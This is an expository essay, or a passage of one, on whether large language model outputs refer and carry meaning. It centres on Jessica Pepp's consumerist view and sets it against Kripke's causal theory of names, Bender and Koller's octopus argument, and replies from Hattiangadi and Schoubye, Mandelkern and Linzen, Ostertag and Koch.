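# Jessica Pepp on whether language model outputs refer and communicate

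## What it takes for a word to refer, and why language models raise doubts

Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether the text that large language models produce means anything, and in particular whether the names in it stand for things in the world. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, introduce the dispute with an example from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. A user asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain, and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain".

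We can ask three questions about that output: does the word "Madrid" refer to the city, is the sentence true, and has the system told the user anything? The second depends on the first, because unless "Madrid" picks out a place, the rest of the sentence has nothing to be true of. With a human speaker the answers usually go together, so the questions are easy to confuse. But suppose a passenger finds an old school quiz on a train and reads in it that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The sentence is about Madrid and it is true, yet nobody has told the passenger anything. Stone and Stojnić consider only the words, not what Claude itself might mean by them, which they think is a harder question.

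Jessica Pepp, a philosopher of language at Uppsala University, has worked on reference for most of her career. She wrote her doctoral dissertation on it at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2012, and her Uppsala staff page, *Jessica Pepp*, lists papers on the subject from 2009 onwards. In *Reference without intentions in large language models*, published in the journal *Inquiry* in 2025, she argues that a model's words can refer even if the model intends nothing.

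### What the speaker has in mind and what the word stands for

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for, as between "Madrid" and the city. In *Naming and Necessity*, his 1970 lectures, the philosopher Saul Kripke gives a case that shows why we need to distinguish two kinds of reference. Someone sees a man, takes him for Smith, and says "Smith is raking the leaves", but the man is Jones. The speaker's reference is Jones, the person the speaker has in mind. The semantic reference, which is what the word itself stands for on that occasion, is still Smith. Kripke points out that the speaker would take the statement back on learning who the man was, which would be odd if "Smith" had briefly become a name for Jones.

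Kripke developed the distinction in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), a response to the philosopher Keith Donnellan. Donnellan had drawn attention to speakers who pick someone out with a description that does not fit, such as "the man drinking champagne" for a man whose glass holds sparkling water. According to Smit's summary in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference* (2018), Kripke treats these as further cases in which speaker's reference differs from semantic reference.

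With a chatbot, the doubt is about the speaker's side. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numerical weights. Engineers break a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the weights until the network is good at predicting each token from the ones before it. Given "To be or not to", it should give "be" a high probability. To produce text, the program adds a likely next token, feeds the longer sequence back into the network, and repeats. Developers then train the network further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. The chatbot answers a question about the capital of Spain with "Madrid" because the network gives that word a high probability after the question.

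Nothing in that procedure obviously amounts to having Madrid in mind. If nothing does, the output has no speaker's reference, but it remains open whether "Madrid" can still have its semantic reference.

### How little a speaker needs to know

According to description theories, the leading accounts of names for much of the twentieth century, whether a language model's use of a name refers would depend on the information the model associates with that name. Kripke associates these theories with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell and, in later versions, with John Searle and P. F. Strawson. As he states the view, a speaker associates a cluster of properties with a name and believes that they single out one individual. The name refers to whatever in fact has most of those properties, with more weight given to the important ones. If no single thing fits best, the name refers to nothing. Kripke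 adds that the properties must not themselves presuppose reference. For example, deciding that "Glunk" shall refer to the man one calls "Glunk" does not settle whom the name refers to.

On this view, when a person says "Madrid", the word refers to the city because the city fits what that person believes about Madrid. One awkward result is that the chatbot's sentence would be trivial for somebody whose only belief about Madrid was that it is the capital of Spain. That person could know the sentence was true without looking at the world.

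Donnellan and Kripke attacked the description theory in the 1960s and 1970s, and the best-known cases come from Kripke's lectures. Some involve ignorance. A person in the street might describe Richard Feynman only as "a physicist or something", which fits thousands of people, but Kripke thinks that person still uses "Feynman" as a name for Feynman. Other cases involve error. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. If so, the description theory implies that everyone who says "Gödel" has been talking about Schmidt. Kripke replies, "We simply are not." In a real example he gives, many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered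 them first. People who credit Peano with the axioms have a false belief about Peano, not a true one about Dedekind.

A defender might choose a safer description, such as "the man to whom people attribute the proof". But people can only attribute the proof to Gödel if they are already referring to him, and if everyone fixed the name's reference this way, it would never come to refer to anyone. Strawson had suggested that one person's reference may depend on another's, so that by "Gödel" I mean the man Joe calls "Gödel". This is closer to Kripke's own view, but it makes reference depend on remembering where one got the name. Kripke imagines a speaker who learned "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator but wrongly recalls getting it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The speaker still refers to the orator, because reference depends on where the name actually came from, not where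 the speaker thinks it came from.

These cases show that a speaker can refer to something while knowing hardly anything about it or having mostly false beliefs about it, which makes reference much easier for people and perhaps for machines. It is less clear that they show a speaker can refer to something without thinking of it. Pepp (2016), in *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, separates two claims in Frege and Russell's view: that a name refers to a thing because the speaker is thinking of that thing, and that thinking of a thing requires some means of working out which thing it is. The Feynman and Gödel cases count directly against the second claim. But the person in the street may well be thinking of Feynman, however dimly, so the cases do not show that a name could refer when whatever produced it was thinking of nothing, as may be true of a language model.

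### The chain, and the aardvark

Kripke's alternative starts with what he calls an initial baptism, in which someone attaches a name to a thing by pointing at it or describing it. Parents name a baby, for example. An astronomer can name a planet nobody has yet seen by attaching the name to whatever is disturbing the orbits of certain other planets, as Kripke supposes Le Verrier may have done with Neptune. The description is used only at the start, to fix what the name refers to, and the name does not become shorthand for it.

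The parents then talk about the child to their friends, other people meet the child, and they pass the name on to people who never will. A later speaker who picked up "Feynman" in the market place, and has forgotten from whom, refers to Feynman because a chain of uses leads back to him. The speaker does not have to know anything about the chain. It is enough, or nearly enough, to belong to a community that passed the name along.

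Kripke also thinks that anyone who picks up a name from someone else must intend from the start to keep the reference it had for that person. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, his "Napoleon" refers to the aardvark, even though a causal chain runs from his use, through the people he heard it from, back to the Emperor of the French. Anyone who later learns the pet's name from him will also be causally connected to the Emperor, but not in the way reference requires. Kripke wonders whether a similar change of reference explains why children who talk about Santa Claus do not refer to the historical saint behind the name.

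Kripke acknowledges that his account is unfinished. In another of his cases, a teacher tells a class that George Smith was the first to square the circle. The teacher has made up the name, but it happens to belong to the teacher's neighbour. Kripke doubts that the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour, but says he is not sure. He offers a "better picture" than the description theory, without giving necessary and sufficient conditions for reference. He also does not explain reference from scratch, because he assumes that people can intend to keep a name's reference.

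A chatbot's "Madrid" is causally connected to the city through many earlier uses of the word. Millions of people have written "Madrid" to refer to the city, and engineers used their text to set the weights that make the chatbot produce it. The aardvark case shows that a causal connection is not sufficient for reference. But in that case somebody decides to put the name to a new use, and nobody has done that with the chatbot's "Madrid". Whether this difference helps depends on how one reads the condition. If it only rules out new namings, the chatbot may meet it. Read literally, the condition requires an intention, so the chatbot meets it only if it has one.

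### The case for saying that readers supply the meaning

The present dispute began in computational linguistics, with a broader claim about meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across by using them. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning, however much form it gets.

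Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. The octopus manages small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar-looking messages, and A may be satisfied. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. In their view, A had supplied all the meaning in the octopus's replies.

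A year later Bender, Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, turned this into a warning about readers. A stochastic parrot, as Bender defines it in a set of slides, is a system that stitches linguistic forms together haphazardly, without any reference to meaning. People cannot help interpreting fluent text in their own language as the expression of somebody's intent. If nobody is on the other side, Bender and colleagues wrote, the meaning they find is "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language". Taken together, the two papers suggest this argument:

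1. Words have meaning, on a given occasion, only if whatever produces them has a communicative intention.
2. A language model trained on text has no communicative intentions.
3. So its output has no meaning, and readers supply the meaning they seem to find there.

Bender and Koller do not quite establish that meaning needs an intention behind it. They distinguish communicative intent from conventional meaning, which an expression has across all its uses, and in the octopus story they describe A as recovering the conventional meaning that English associates with the octopus's messages. On their account, then, the messages do have a conventional meaning, and "rope" in them could stand for rope even though the octopus never grasped that meaning.

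Philosophy of language offers the sceptic more support, which Stone and Stojnić trace to Paul Grice, who wanted to explain what words mean in terms of what speakers mean, and to David Kaplan, who held that even the identity of a word depends on intention. If someone says there is a racket in the closet, the speaker's intention determines whether that is the word for a noise or the word for sports equipment. By that standard, a system without intentions has not even produced the name "Madrid". Stephen Neale and Stephen Schiffer add that intending to refer to a particular thing is a kind of communicative intention. If they are right, the sceptic's requirement already covers the intention to refer; otherwise, a speaker could meet Kripke's condition without trying to communicate anything.

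Stone and Stojnić think this view ties meaning too closely to intention, even for human speakers. A doctor means to text a child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse carries out a test at four, she can fairly claim to have followed instructions, although the doctor intended to give none. This is a good case against equating what words mean with what their producer has in mind. It is weaker support for the claim that a chatbot's words have meaning, because the doctor did intend something by the text, though for a different reader.

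Newer models affect the claim that models lack intentions in a different way. Bender and Koller expected the octopus in their thought experiment to fail a Turing test, in which a judge must tell machine from human by conversation. When they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Millière and Buckner report that current models reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. Bender and Koller also limited their argument to systems trained only to predict text, and allowed that other kinds of training data might teach some meaning. Today's chatbots are also trained on human rankings.

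So the sceptic now needs a different reason to deny that chatbots have intentions, and Stone and Stojnić, who are not sceptics about meaning, provide one. The later training rewards particular strings of text for suiting a conversation. It need not consistently reward getting a definite message across, and it could reward a word like "yes" regardless of what the word affirms. It also tracks the average preferences of paid raters, whereas a communicative intention would be directed at the mind of the present user. Stone and Stojnić conclude that chatbots "may well lack" the relevant intentions, which seems about as strong a conclusion as the evidence allows.

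Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye have since given the sceptical position a more explicit philosophical defence in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (2025). They argue that models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions for their words to have meaning. They also reject the proposal that deference could replace these intentions, where deference means using a word with whatever reference it has for the people one got it from. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the output, so on their view a user could learn what the capital of Spain is from a meaningless sentence produced by Claude.

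In their survey, Millière and Buckner find that the answers now depend largely on what each side already believes about how words get their meaning. Some philosophers locate meaning in the inferential connections between concepts rather than in reference, and a model might pick up those connections from text. The main reply relies on Kripke's chain. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words may refer if the model counts as part of a linguistic community with the right history. Gary Ostertag has objected that Kripke's condition on the receiver's intention is still an obstacle. Pepp responds by dropping the condition.

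## Pepp's argument that text can have meaning without a speaker's intentions

Pepp opens her *Inquiry* paper with Donnellan's and Kripke's critiques of description theories, but she explains her reasoning most clearly in the abstract of a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* The talk concerns meaning in general, not only reference, and in the abstract she discusses the sceptical argument that readers supply the meaning.

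Pepp borrows Kaplan's distinction between subjectivist and consumerist semantics. According to subjectivist semantics, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them. According to consumerist semantics, speakers are consumers of words that already have meanings in the language, whatever the speakers believe or intend. For example, a tourist who reads a sentence aloud from a Spanish phrase book without understanding it has still produced a meaningful Spanish sentence.

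Pepp argues that people who call the meaning of chatbot text an illusion have assumed that all meaning is subjectivist. She thinks human language has both subjectivist and consumerist meaning, while a model's output has only consumerist meaning. Chatbot text therefore has meaning, though it differs from human text in an important way.

Pepp's argument works only if the language can give text meaning without a speaker's intention. A sceptic can agree that the language contributes something and still say that the intention is also necessary, just as a cheque needs both an amount and a signature. On this view, the language offers several meanings and the speaker's intention has to pick one.

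### Her earlier theory of names

The consumerist half of this argument is surprising, because Pepp had argued for years that convention does not settle what a name refers to. In *Semantic Reference Not by Convention?* (2009), she holds that the referent of a word on a given occasion is part of the history of how that utterance came about. Convention only helps us work out what the referent is. She compares this to a company that gives its staff email addresses of the form firstname.lastname. The policy lets you guess who owns theodore.thomas, but the address belongs to whoever the technician assigned it to, and the technician may have made a mistake.

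Pepp's main argument concerns new names. Someone sees a strange-looking person and declares, "Garsaloosius walks among us." No convention covers "Garsaloosius" yet, but Pepp thinks it already refers. If first uses did not refer, no convention of using the name to refer could develop from them. Pepp admits that convention could take over later, once it exists, but she finds this reply ad hoc.

In a 2009 paper, Pepp left open what kind of history reference requires. People knew that the things they saw somehow gave rise to their seeing them long before there was a science of vision, and she thought our understanding of reference was at a similar stage. Nothing in the paper rules out reference by a chatbot, since the city of Madrid is part of the history of a chatbot's "Madrid". But the engineers who trained the chatbot are also part of that history, and the word does not refer to them.

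By 2016 she had a more definite answer. Pepp argues that a name refers to a thing because the speaker's thinking of that thing gave rise to the utterance. Suppose someone hears about Cicero, forgets his name, and later has only a sense that she meant to ask about something. When she says, "That is something I wanted to ask about", she refers to Cicero, though she has neither his name nor a description that singles him out. If her thinking of Cicero makes her words refer to him in this case, Pepp suggests, it probably also does so when she remembers his name.

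Pepp also doubts that resembling a practice is enough to make something part of it. A foreigner in Britain who absent-mindedly holds up two fingers, palm inwards, will cause offence, but Pepp denies that the British custom of insulting people this way makes the movement an insult.

This theory seems to rule out reference by a machine that thinks of nothing. But it does not make intention decide what a speaker refers to. In 2016 Pepp said that a speaker cannot turn her own utterance into a mere playback of someone else's by intending to, any more than she could turn a photograph of one twin into a photograph of the other. Accepting reference without intentions therefore departs less from her theory than accepting reference without thought. One could keep a single theory by saying that a model does think of Madrid, since Pepp does not require a thinker to be able to identify what she is thinking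 of. But if a model's meaning is exclusively consumerist, as she says in the talk, it does not come from anything the model thinks.

The 2016 draft contains a better solution. Pepp allows that a photocopied name refers to whatever the original referred to, and that a recorded name does too when someone plays it back. The same may hold in the children's game of telephone, where each child tries to repeat a whisper exactly. In these cases the copy refers because the original did, and nobody has to think of the referent.

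She then imagines a person who speaks by splicing together recordings of other people's words. In Pepp's view, the recorded words inherit their original reference unless the speaker uses them to refer. If the speaker absent-mindedly presses a button and plays a recording of "Bianchi" that was about the bicycle company, the sound still refers to the company. If the speaker uses the same recording to talk about the philosopher Andrea Bianchi, it refers to the philosopher, whatever the original referred to.

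A chatbot is like this machine with nobody pressing the buttons. If no thinking produces its words, nothing cancels the reference they inherit. Pepp did not draw this conclusion in 2016, but it would let her keep her theory of speakers and add a second kind of reference for text that no thinking produced.

She has since accepted two kinds of reference in a different setting. In *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* (2025), Michael Devitt, who has defended a causal theory of names since the 1970s, replies to one of her later papers and reports that she now gives a "duality" answer to the question of what makes a name refer. The two kinds come from Donnellan's distinction between using a description for someone in particular and using it for whoever fits, which she extends to names. She is evidently willing to let names refer in more than one way, though neither kind is a copy.

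Her earlier work is harder to reconcile with the claim that human meaning is partly consumerist. In 2016 she wrote that the practice of calling Aristotle "Aristotle" keeps people thinking and talking about him, but does not make their uses of the name refer to him. In the talk, she says the language itself gives people's words meaning. She may have changed her mind, or the newer claim may be mainly about words other than names, since she limited her 2016 argument to names.

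### Which "bat" is stuck in the window?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the language cannot determine what a text means without intentions. Their main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". English has two words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. They imagine that Sita sees something in the window, takes it for the animal, and says the sentence. Everyone else can see that it is the sports kind, and they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, neither her listeners nor the scene settled what "bat" meant, and they conclude that her intention helped to settle it.

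Pepp cannot answer this just by pointing to English, because English contains both words. Something about the occasion has to determine which one it is.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. A string of letters means nothing in itself and could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give it a meaning, but they differ between communities. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain. A speaker therefore has to adopt one set of conventions, which requires some beliefs about what the words mean and some intention to express a thought with them. These attitudes need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention consists in the first concept leading her to speak. They argue that models have no comparable attitudes, so even an unambiguous word in a model's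 output is meaningless.

Stone and Stojnić offer a reply based on slips of the tongue. In the psychological models they draw on, a speaker starts with a concept, which activates an entry in a mental dictionary. The activation spreads to related entries, and the speaker selects the most active one before assembling the sounds. Sometimes the speaker selects the wrong entry, and a person who means to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat". A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might say "Rats belong to the family Felidae", and would lose the point. The contestant has said something false about rats without intending to use the word "rats". Stone and Stojnić conclude that the entry a speaker selects, together with its history, fixes which word it is, and the conventions of the language fix what the word means.

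This also explains Sita's case. She intended to use the word for the animal and selected that word, so we cannot learn from her case whether the intention or the selection matters. In a slip, the speaker selects a different word from the one intended, and our judgement follows the selection. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that the contestant intended to speak English and has a concept of rats. The slip therefore counts against the claim that a specific intention fixes each word, but it does not show that words could have meaning without a mind involved in producing them.

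A language model first encodes the letters "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever word they spell. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude from this that a model cannot select one "bat" over the other. But as Stone and Stojnić explain, the network then recomputes the vector using the surrounding text. Training pushes occurrences of "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" in one direction and those near "din" and "banging" in another, and there is strong evidence that models generally separate the senses of a word this way.

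Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a chatbot that is asked whether any mammals can fly and answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". They hold that even in this answer there is no fact about what "bat" means. That is hard to accept if the process that produced the word distinguishes the animal from the equipment. If a model produced "A bat is stuck in the window" with no preceding text, it might not favour either the word for the animal or the word for the equipment, and then "bat" might have no definite meaning. But that problem would be limited to the one sentence.

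Pronouns are more difficult. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. Stone and Stojnić think linguistic rules settle such cases. Their evidence is the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People tend to hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, but if they were simply looking for the most sensible intention, they should choose Thatcher. This is good evidence for a rule, but by Stone and Stojnić's own account such rules apply only once a sentence has a definite structure. Many sentences have more than one possible structure, so something still has to select the structure, just as something had to select "bat".

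Pepp could adopt this account of selection, but then the contrast she draws between human and machine text would no longer be a contrast in what the words mean. Stone and Stojnić say that the same things fix the meaning of words in people and in machines, and that intentions determine only what a speaker means by them. In Pepp's terms, human sentences would then have only consumerist meaning too.

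### Using a word as one received it

Even a consumerist may have to require that speakers intend to say the particular words they use. The tourist with the phrase book does not know what the Spanish sentence means but does intend to say it. Kaplan, from whom Pepp takes the distinction, held that which word a speaker utters depends on an intention like this, and Kripke set a similar condition on receiving a name.

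Devitt rejects any such requirement, for people as well as machines, and writes that "referential intentions should have no place in a theory of language". He thinks we borrow names by a largely unconscious process. A later use of a name refers to Aristotle because it comes from an ability that a chain of such borrowings produced, and the speaker need not defer to anyone or even remember having borrowed the name. This helps Pepp argue that words can refer without a speaker's intentions, but not that they can refer without a speaker's thoughts, because Devitt explains the convention for a name as a convention of using it to express thoughts about its bearer. A speaker takes part in that convention by being disposed to use the name this way.

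Stone and Stojnić go further with a comparison to chess programs. A chess program's outputs count as moves in chess even though the program does not intend to follow the rules. It is enough that its designers built it to produce legal moves. On this view, the people who maintain the game and build the program have intentions, but the program needs none to make a move.

This seems the most plausible answer for words too. A person can always give a word a new use, as in Kripke's aardvark example, so it can matter whether they meant to keep the old one. When a word has not been given a new use, it is hard to see what an intention to keep the old use would add.

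### Photocopies

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald give a different argument that chatbot text has meaning, comparing a language model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* gets its meaning from the book, even though the copier intends nothing. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye present the view, a model's output has derived meaning because the model learned from meaningful text and is causally sensitive to intelligibility, that is, to whether someone could understand an expression in line with the conventions of a language.

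Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning, but only because a copier starts with a meaningful text and preserves it. If an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like the sentence about the bat, a photograph of the trail would mean no more than the trail does. A careless enough handwritten copy of *Silent Spring* might lose Carson's meaning. A language model does not preserve a text as a copier does.

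They also deny that models are sensitive to intelligibility. Suppose a community spoke a language with English grammar but very different meanings, and its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would plausibly end up with the same weights and produce the same strings. This is a fair objection to Lederman and Mahowald's second reason, but it does not refute derived meaning in general. A photocopier in that community would also print the same marks as ours, and its copies would still mean what the originals meant there.

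Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite Pepp's *Inquiry* paper alongside Lederman and Mahowald for the idea that model outputs have derived meaning, like the outputs of a copying device. Her 2016 remarks about photocopies and recordings make this grouping natural. In the talk, though, she says that meaning comes from the language, not from an earlier text. A sentence nobody has written before can then have meaning, because its words already have meanings in the language and the grammar combines them. If meaning could pass only from a text to its copy, such a sentence would have no original to inherit meaning from. The objection that models do not preserve whole texts therefore does not apply to the view Pepp states in the talk.

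It arises again for single words, especially names. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, against Cappelen and Dever, that millions of people are called Muhammad, while a model has one vector for the name. They ask whether a chatbot that tells one of these people his credit score is really talking about a famous boxer. A model's use of "Muhammad" traces back to many utterances about different people, unlike the last child's whisper in a game of telephone, which traces back to a single utterance.

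Steffen Koch suggests in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that training may be a mechanism that sustains reference, but when people share a name, it would have to sustain reference to the right person. The conversation may solve this problem in the credit-score case. If the customer has just typed his name, or the bank's records have supplied it, the chatbot is repeating a use of the name that was already about him.

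The argument has a clearer limit when a name is new. Stone and Stojnić describe a task in which Lederman and Mahowald had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, rename a real historical figure and state some facts about them. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Because the name is new, it cannot have inherited its reference from earlier uses, so they conclude that it refers only if GPT-4 intended it to.

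Stone and Stojnić disagree. They imagine a friend who tries to describe Paul Barras, another politician of the Revolution, but misremembers the facts and writes much the same thing. They think the friend's text is still about Robespierre. If they are right, a new name can refer without an intention, because the description and the circumstances settle who bears it. Its reference would still not be consumerist, because the name did not already exist in English. If a model's words have only consumerist meaning, then "Marion Starlight" referred to nobody when GPT-4 first produced it, and could begin to refer only once people started using it as a name for Robespierre.

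## Two other routes to reference: Mandelkern and Linzen, and Cappelen and Dever

Unlike "Marion Starlight", most names that chatbots produce have a long history of use. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this history may be enough for a model's words to refer. Mandelkern, a philosopher, and Linzen, a linguist, wrote the paper to introduce semantic externalism to people who build and study language models. Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends at least partly on facts outside the user's mind.

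### A false sentence about Peano

Their main example is a student, Luke, who has never heard of Peano until he reads a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The proof was actually Gödel's. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, his message is false because Peano didn't prove this, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano. If it referred to whoever fitted Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true.

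Suppose that ants at a picnic happen to trace the same words in the sand. Somebody could read a meaning into the trail, but the trail is not about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think the difference is that Luke got the name from people whose use of it leads back to Peano, whereas nothing connects the ants to Peano. Luke's case is close to Kripke's own cases of error, but Luke is a better comparison for a language model than Kripke's speakers, because everything he has learned about Peano comes from one piece of text.

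Two cases from the philosopher Hilary Putnam extend the point to common nouns. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, which nobody could tell from H2O without chemistry. Before chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had used it for. In the other case, a speaker cannot tell elms from beeches. If she points to an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong, so her "beech" still refers to beeches. Putnam explains this partly by ordinary speakers' deference to experts about which trees are which.

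### From Luke to language models

Suppose engineers train a model on the sentence Luke read, and it outputs that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. A sceptic will object that the model has only received strings of symbols, which cannot by themselves settle what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people had already used these strings as words to refer to things. Luke's use of "Peano" refers even though he does not know the name's history either.

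This answers the argument from form, but it does not show that the model's "Peano" continues the history. In a draft that Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, Mandelkern and Linzen wrote that models "obviously have the right kind of grounding to refer" if they belong to a linguistic community. In the published paper they say they have no decisive argument either way. Their evidence that models belong is that models interact in ordinary ways, which makes them more like Luke than like the ants. This evidence is weak because Bender and Koller's octopus also managed ordinary small talk, and a sceptic would deny that it had joined the islanders' community. Mandelkern and Linzen add that if *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) is right about derived meaning, a model's words might refer even if the model is outside the community.

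They then ask whether a word can refer only if its user intends it to, and distinguish thick and thin versions of this requirement. On the thick version, Luke must intend "Peano" to refer to whoever fits his main beliefs about Peano. The example already refutes this, because the person who fits them is Gödel. On the thin version, Luke need only intend the word to refer to whatever its history in his community determines. He can do this without thinking about communities or reference, since young children's words refer even though they never think about such things.

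Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even the thin intention. They say it might, partly because predicting writers' next words may require representing what those writers intend. But a model could represent an intention without having it, just as a detective can work out a murderer's plans without sharing them. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the argument that only an intention could settle whether "Kim won't eat the kiwi" is about a fruit or a bird. Like Stone and Stojnić on "bat", they think the model's internal vectors and the surrounding text can settle it.

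The paper's last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages, including "Get me out of here!" and the false claim about Peano. Most people would accept that Izzy refers to Peano, which is good evidence that someone can refer to things while knowing the world only through text. But Izzy wants to get out, so he has intentions, as Luke does. Neither example tests whether a word can refer when its producer has no intentions.

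### Whether a word's history is enough

Some critics reject externalism altogether. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, call their reply an "internalist rejoinder". Internalists think words get their meaning from something inside the speaker's mind. The objections of Gary Ostertag and of Hattiangadi and Schoubye are harder to dismiss because they do not depend on rejecting externalism.

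In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag calls the view that a word's history alone grounds its reference "naïve externalism". Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse this view, but he thinks their optimism depends on it. He argues that to explain why one thing is so rather than another, we have to cite a difference between them. The history of "water" can explain why the word refers on Earth to H2O rather than XYZ, because people used it around H2O and never around XYZ. But that history can't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because oxygen was present wherever H2O was.

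One repair Ostertag considers is to trace "water" back to an original naming, but oxygen was present at that too. Having ordinary speakers defer to chemists looks more promising, since chemists might apply "water" only to pure H2O. But chemists also ask for a glass of water, and even in the laboratory what they count as water varies with the experiment. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to just the right uses, and it is hard to see how they could do that without any beliefs about those uses.

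The oxygen problem shows that causal contact does not settle what a word first comes to refer to, but it is a weaker objection to the claim about models. Something singled out H2O for early speakers, perhaps their intention to name the liquid, long before anyone built a language model. A model does not have to establish the reference of "water" again if it can take over the reference the word already has.

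Ostertag's other point, that Kripke requires each new speaker to intend to keep the name's reference, therefore matters more. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models have such intentions, or if reference does not depend on deference, but he doubts either is true.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye develop the same objection. They attribute to Mandelkern and Linzen a principle of "weak deference": someone's use of a word has its conventional meaning if they acquired the word by interacting with a community that has used it that way. They think acquiring a word this way is not yet deference, because deferring requires an intention to defer, but they do not set the standard very high. In their version of the example, Lucy reads about Peano on a webpage. She defers to its author because she acquired a concept of Peano from it and is disposed to use "Peano" to express thoughts containing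 that concept. If she later gave the name to a pet aardvark, she would form a second concept.

So the difference between Lucy and a model is that Lucy has a concept of Peano. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have such concepts, partly because developers can train the same kind of network on protein structures or brain scans. They argue that the network cannot know whether its vectors encode language or "the brain activity of a fish". An externalist need not accept this argument. In the Twin Earth thought experiment, two speakers are alike on the inside, but their words refer to different things. Similarly, a network's internal states could have come from training on fish brain activity, but they can still refer to Peano if they in fact came from text about him.

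Koch argues that Kripke's chain can hold without an intention to defer. Something must ensure that people who learn a name go on using it as others do, and an intention does this. Afterwards, the name keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. Koch thinks that design replaces the first intention in a model, because engineers build models to use words just as the training texts do. A model without intentions also cannot decide to deviate. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), objects that models neither learn words nor use them in the same way as people. He relies instead on what J. L. Austin called a phatic act, producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Someone can do this with the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means that the dog barks, and the words keep their meaning. Koch, in *What does it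 take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that he did not claim that models and people use the same mechanisms. He adds that a phatic act itself requires an intention to speak the language, since a cough that sounds like "go" is not the word "go". The cough is a poor counterexample, because grammar plays no part in producing it. But Koch is right that grammar alone cannot connect a name to its bearer. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and a stranger happens to have it, he has not referred to the stranger.

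*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also replies to Koch, and denies that a model's names belong to human chains. On this view, the names can still have meaning because of what the model's designers intended.

### Taking the human features out of the theory

Mandelkern and Linzen apply a theory of human names to models without changing it. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), think philosophers must first change the theory, because it relies too much on features peculiar to humans. The book opens with SmartCredit, an imagined program that rates loan applicants such as Lucie. According to a review in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, Cappelen and Dever start from the premise that a program's outputs seem to have the same content as the corresponding human sentences, and ask how the outputs get that content.

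Their answer is to "de-anthropocentrise" externalism, restating it without features that only humans have. For names, they adapt a theory by the philosopher Gareth Evans, who thought Kripke had looked at the wrong causal connection. As Koch explains, Evans was less interested in how speakers passed a name down than in the source of the information they now associate with it. The name refers to the "dominant causal source" of that information, roughly the object responsible for most of it, even if much of it is false. This explains how a name can change its reference without anyone intending it. In Evans's best-known example, "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, and Europeans applied it to the island by mistake. Nearly everything we now associate with the name comes from the island, so the name refers to the island.

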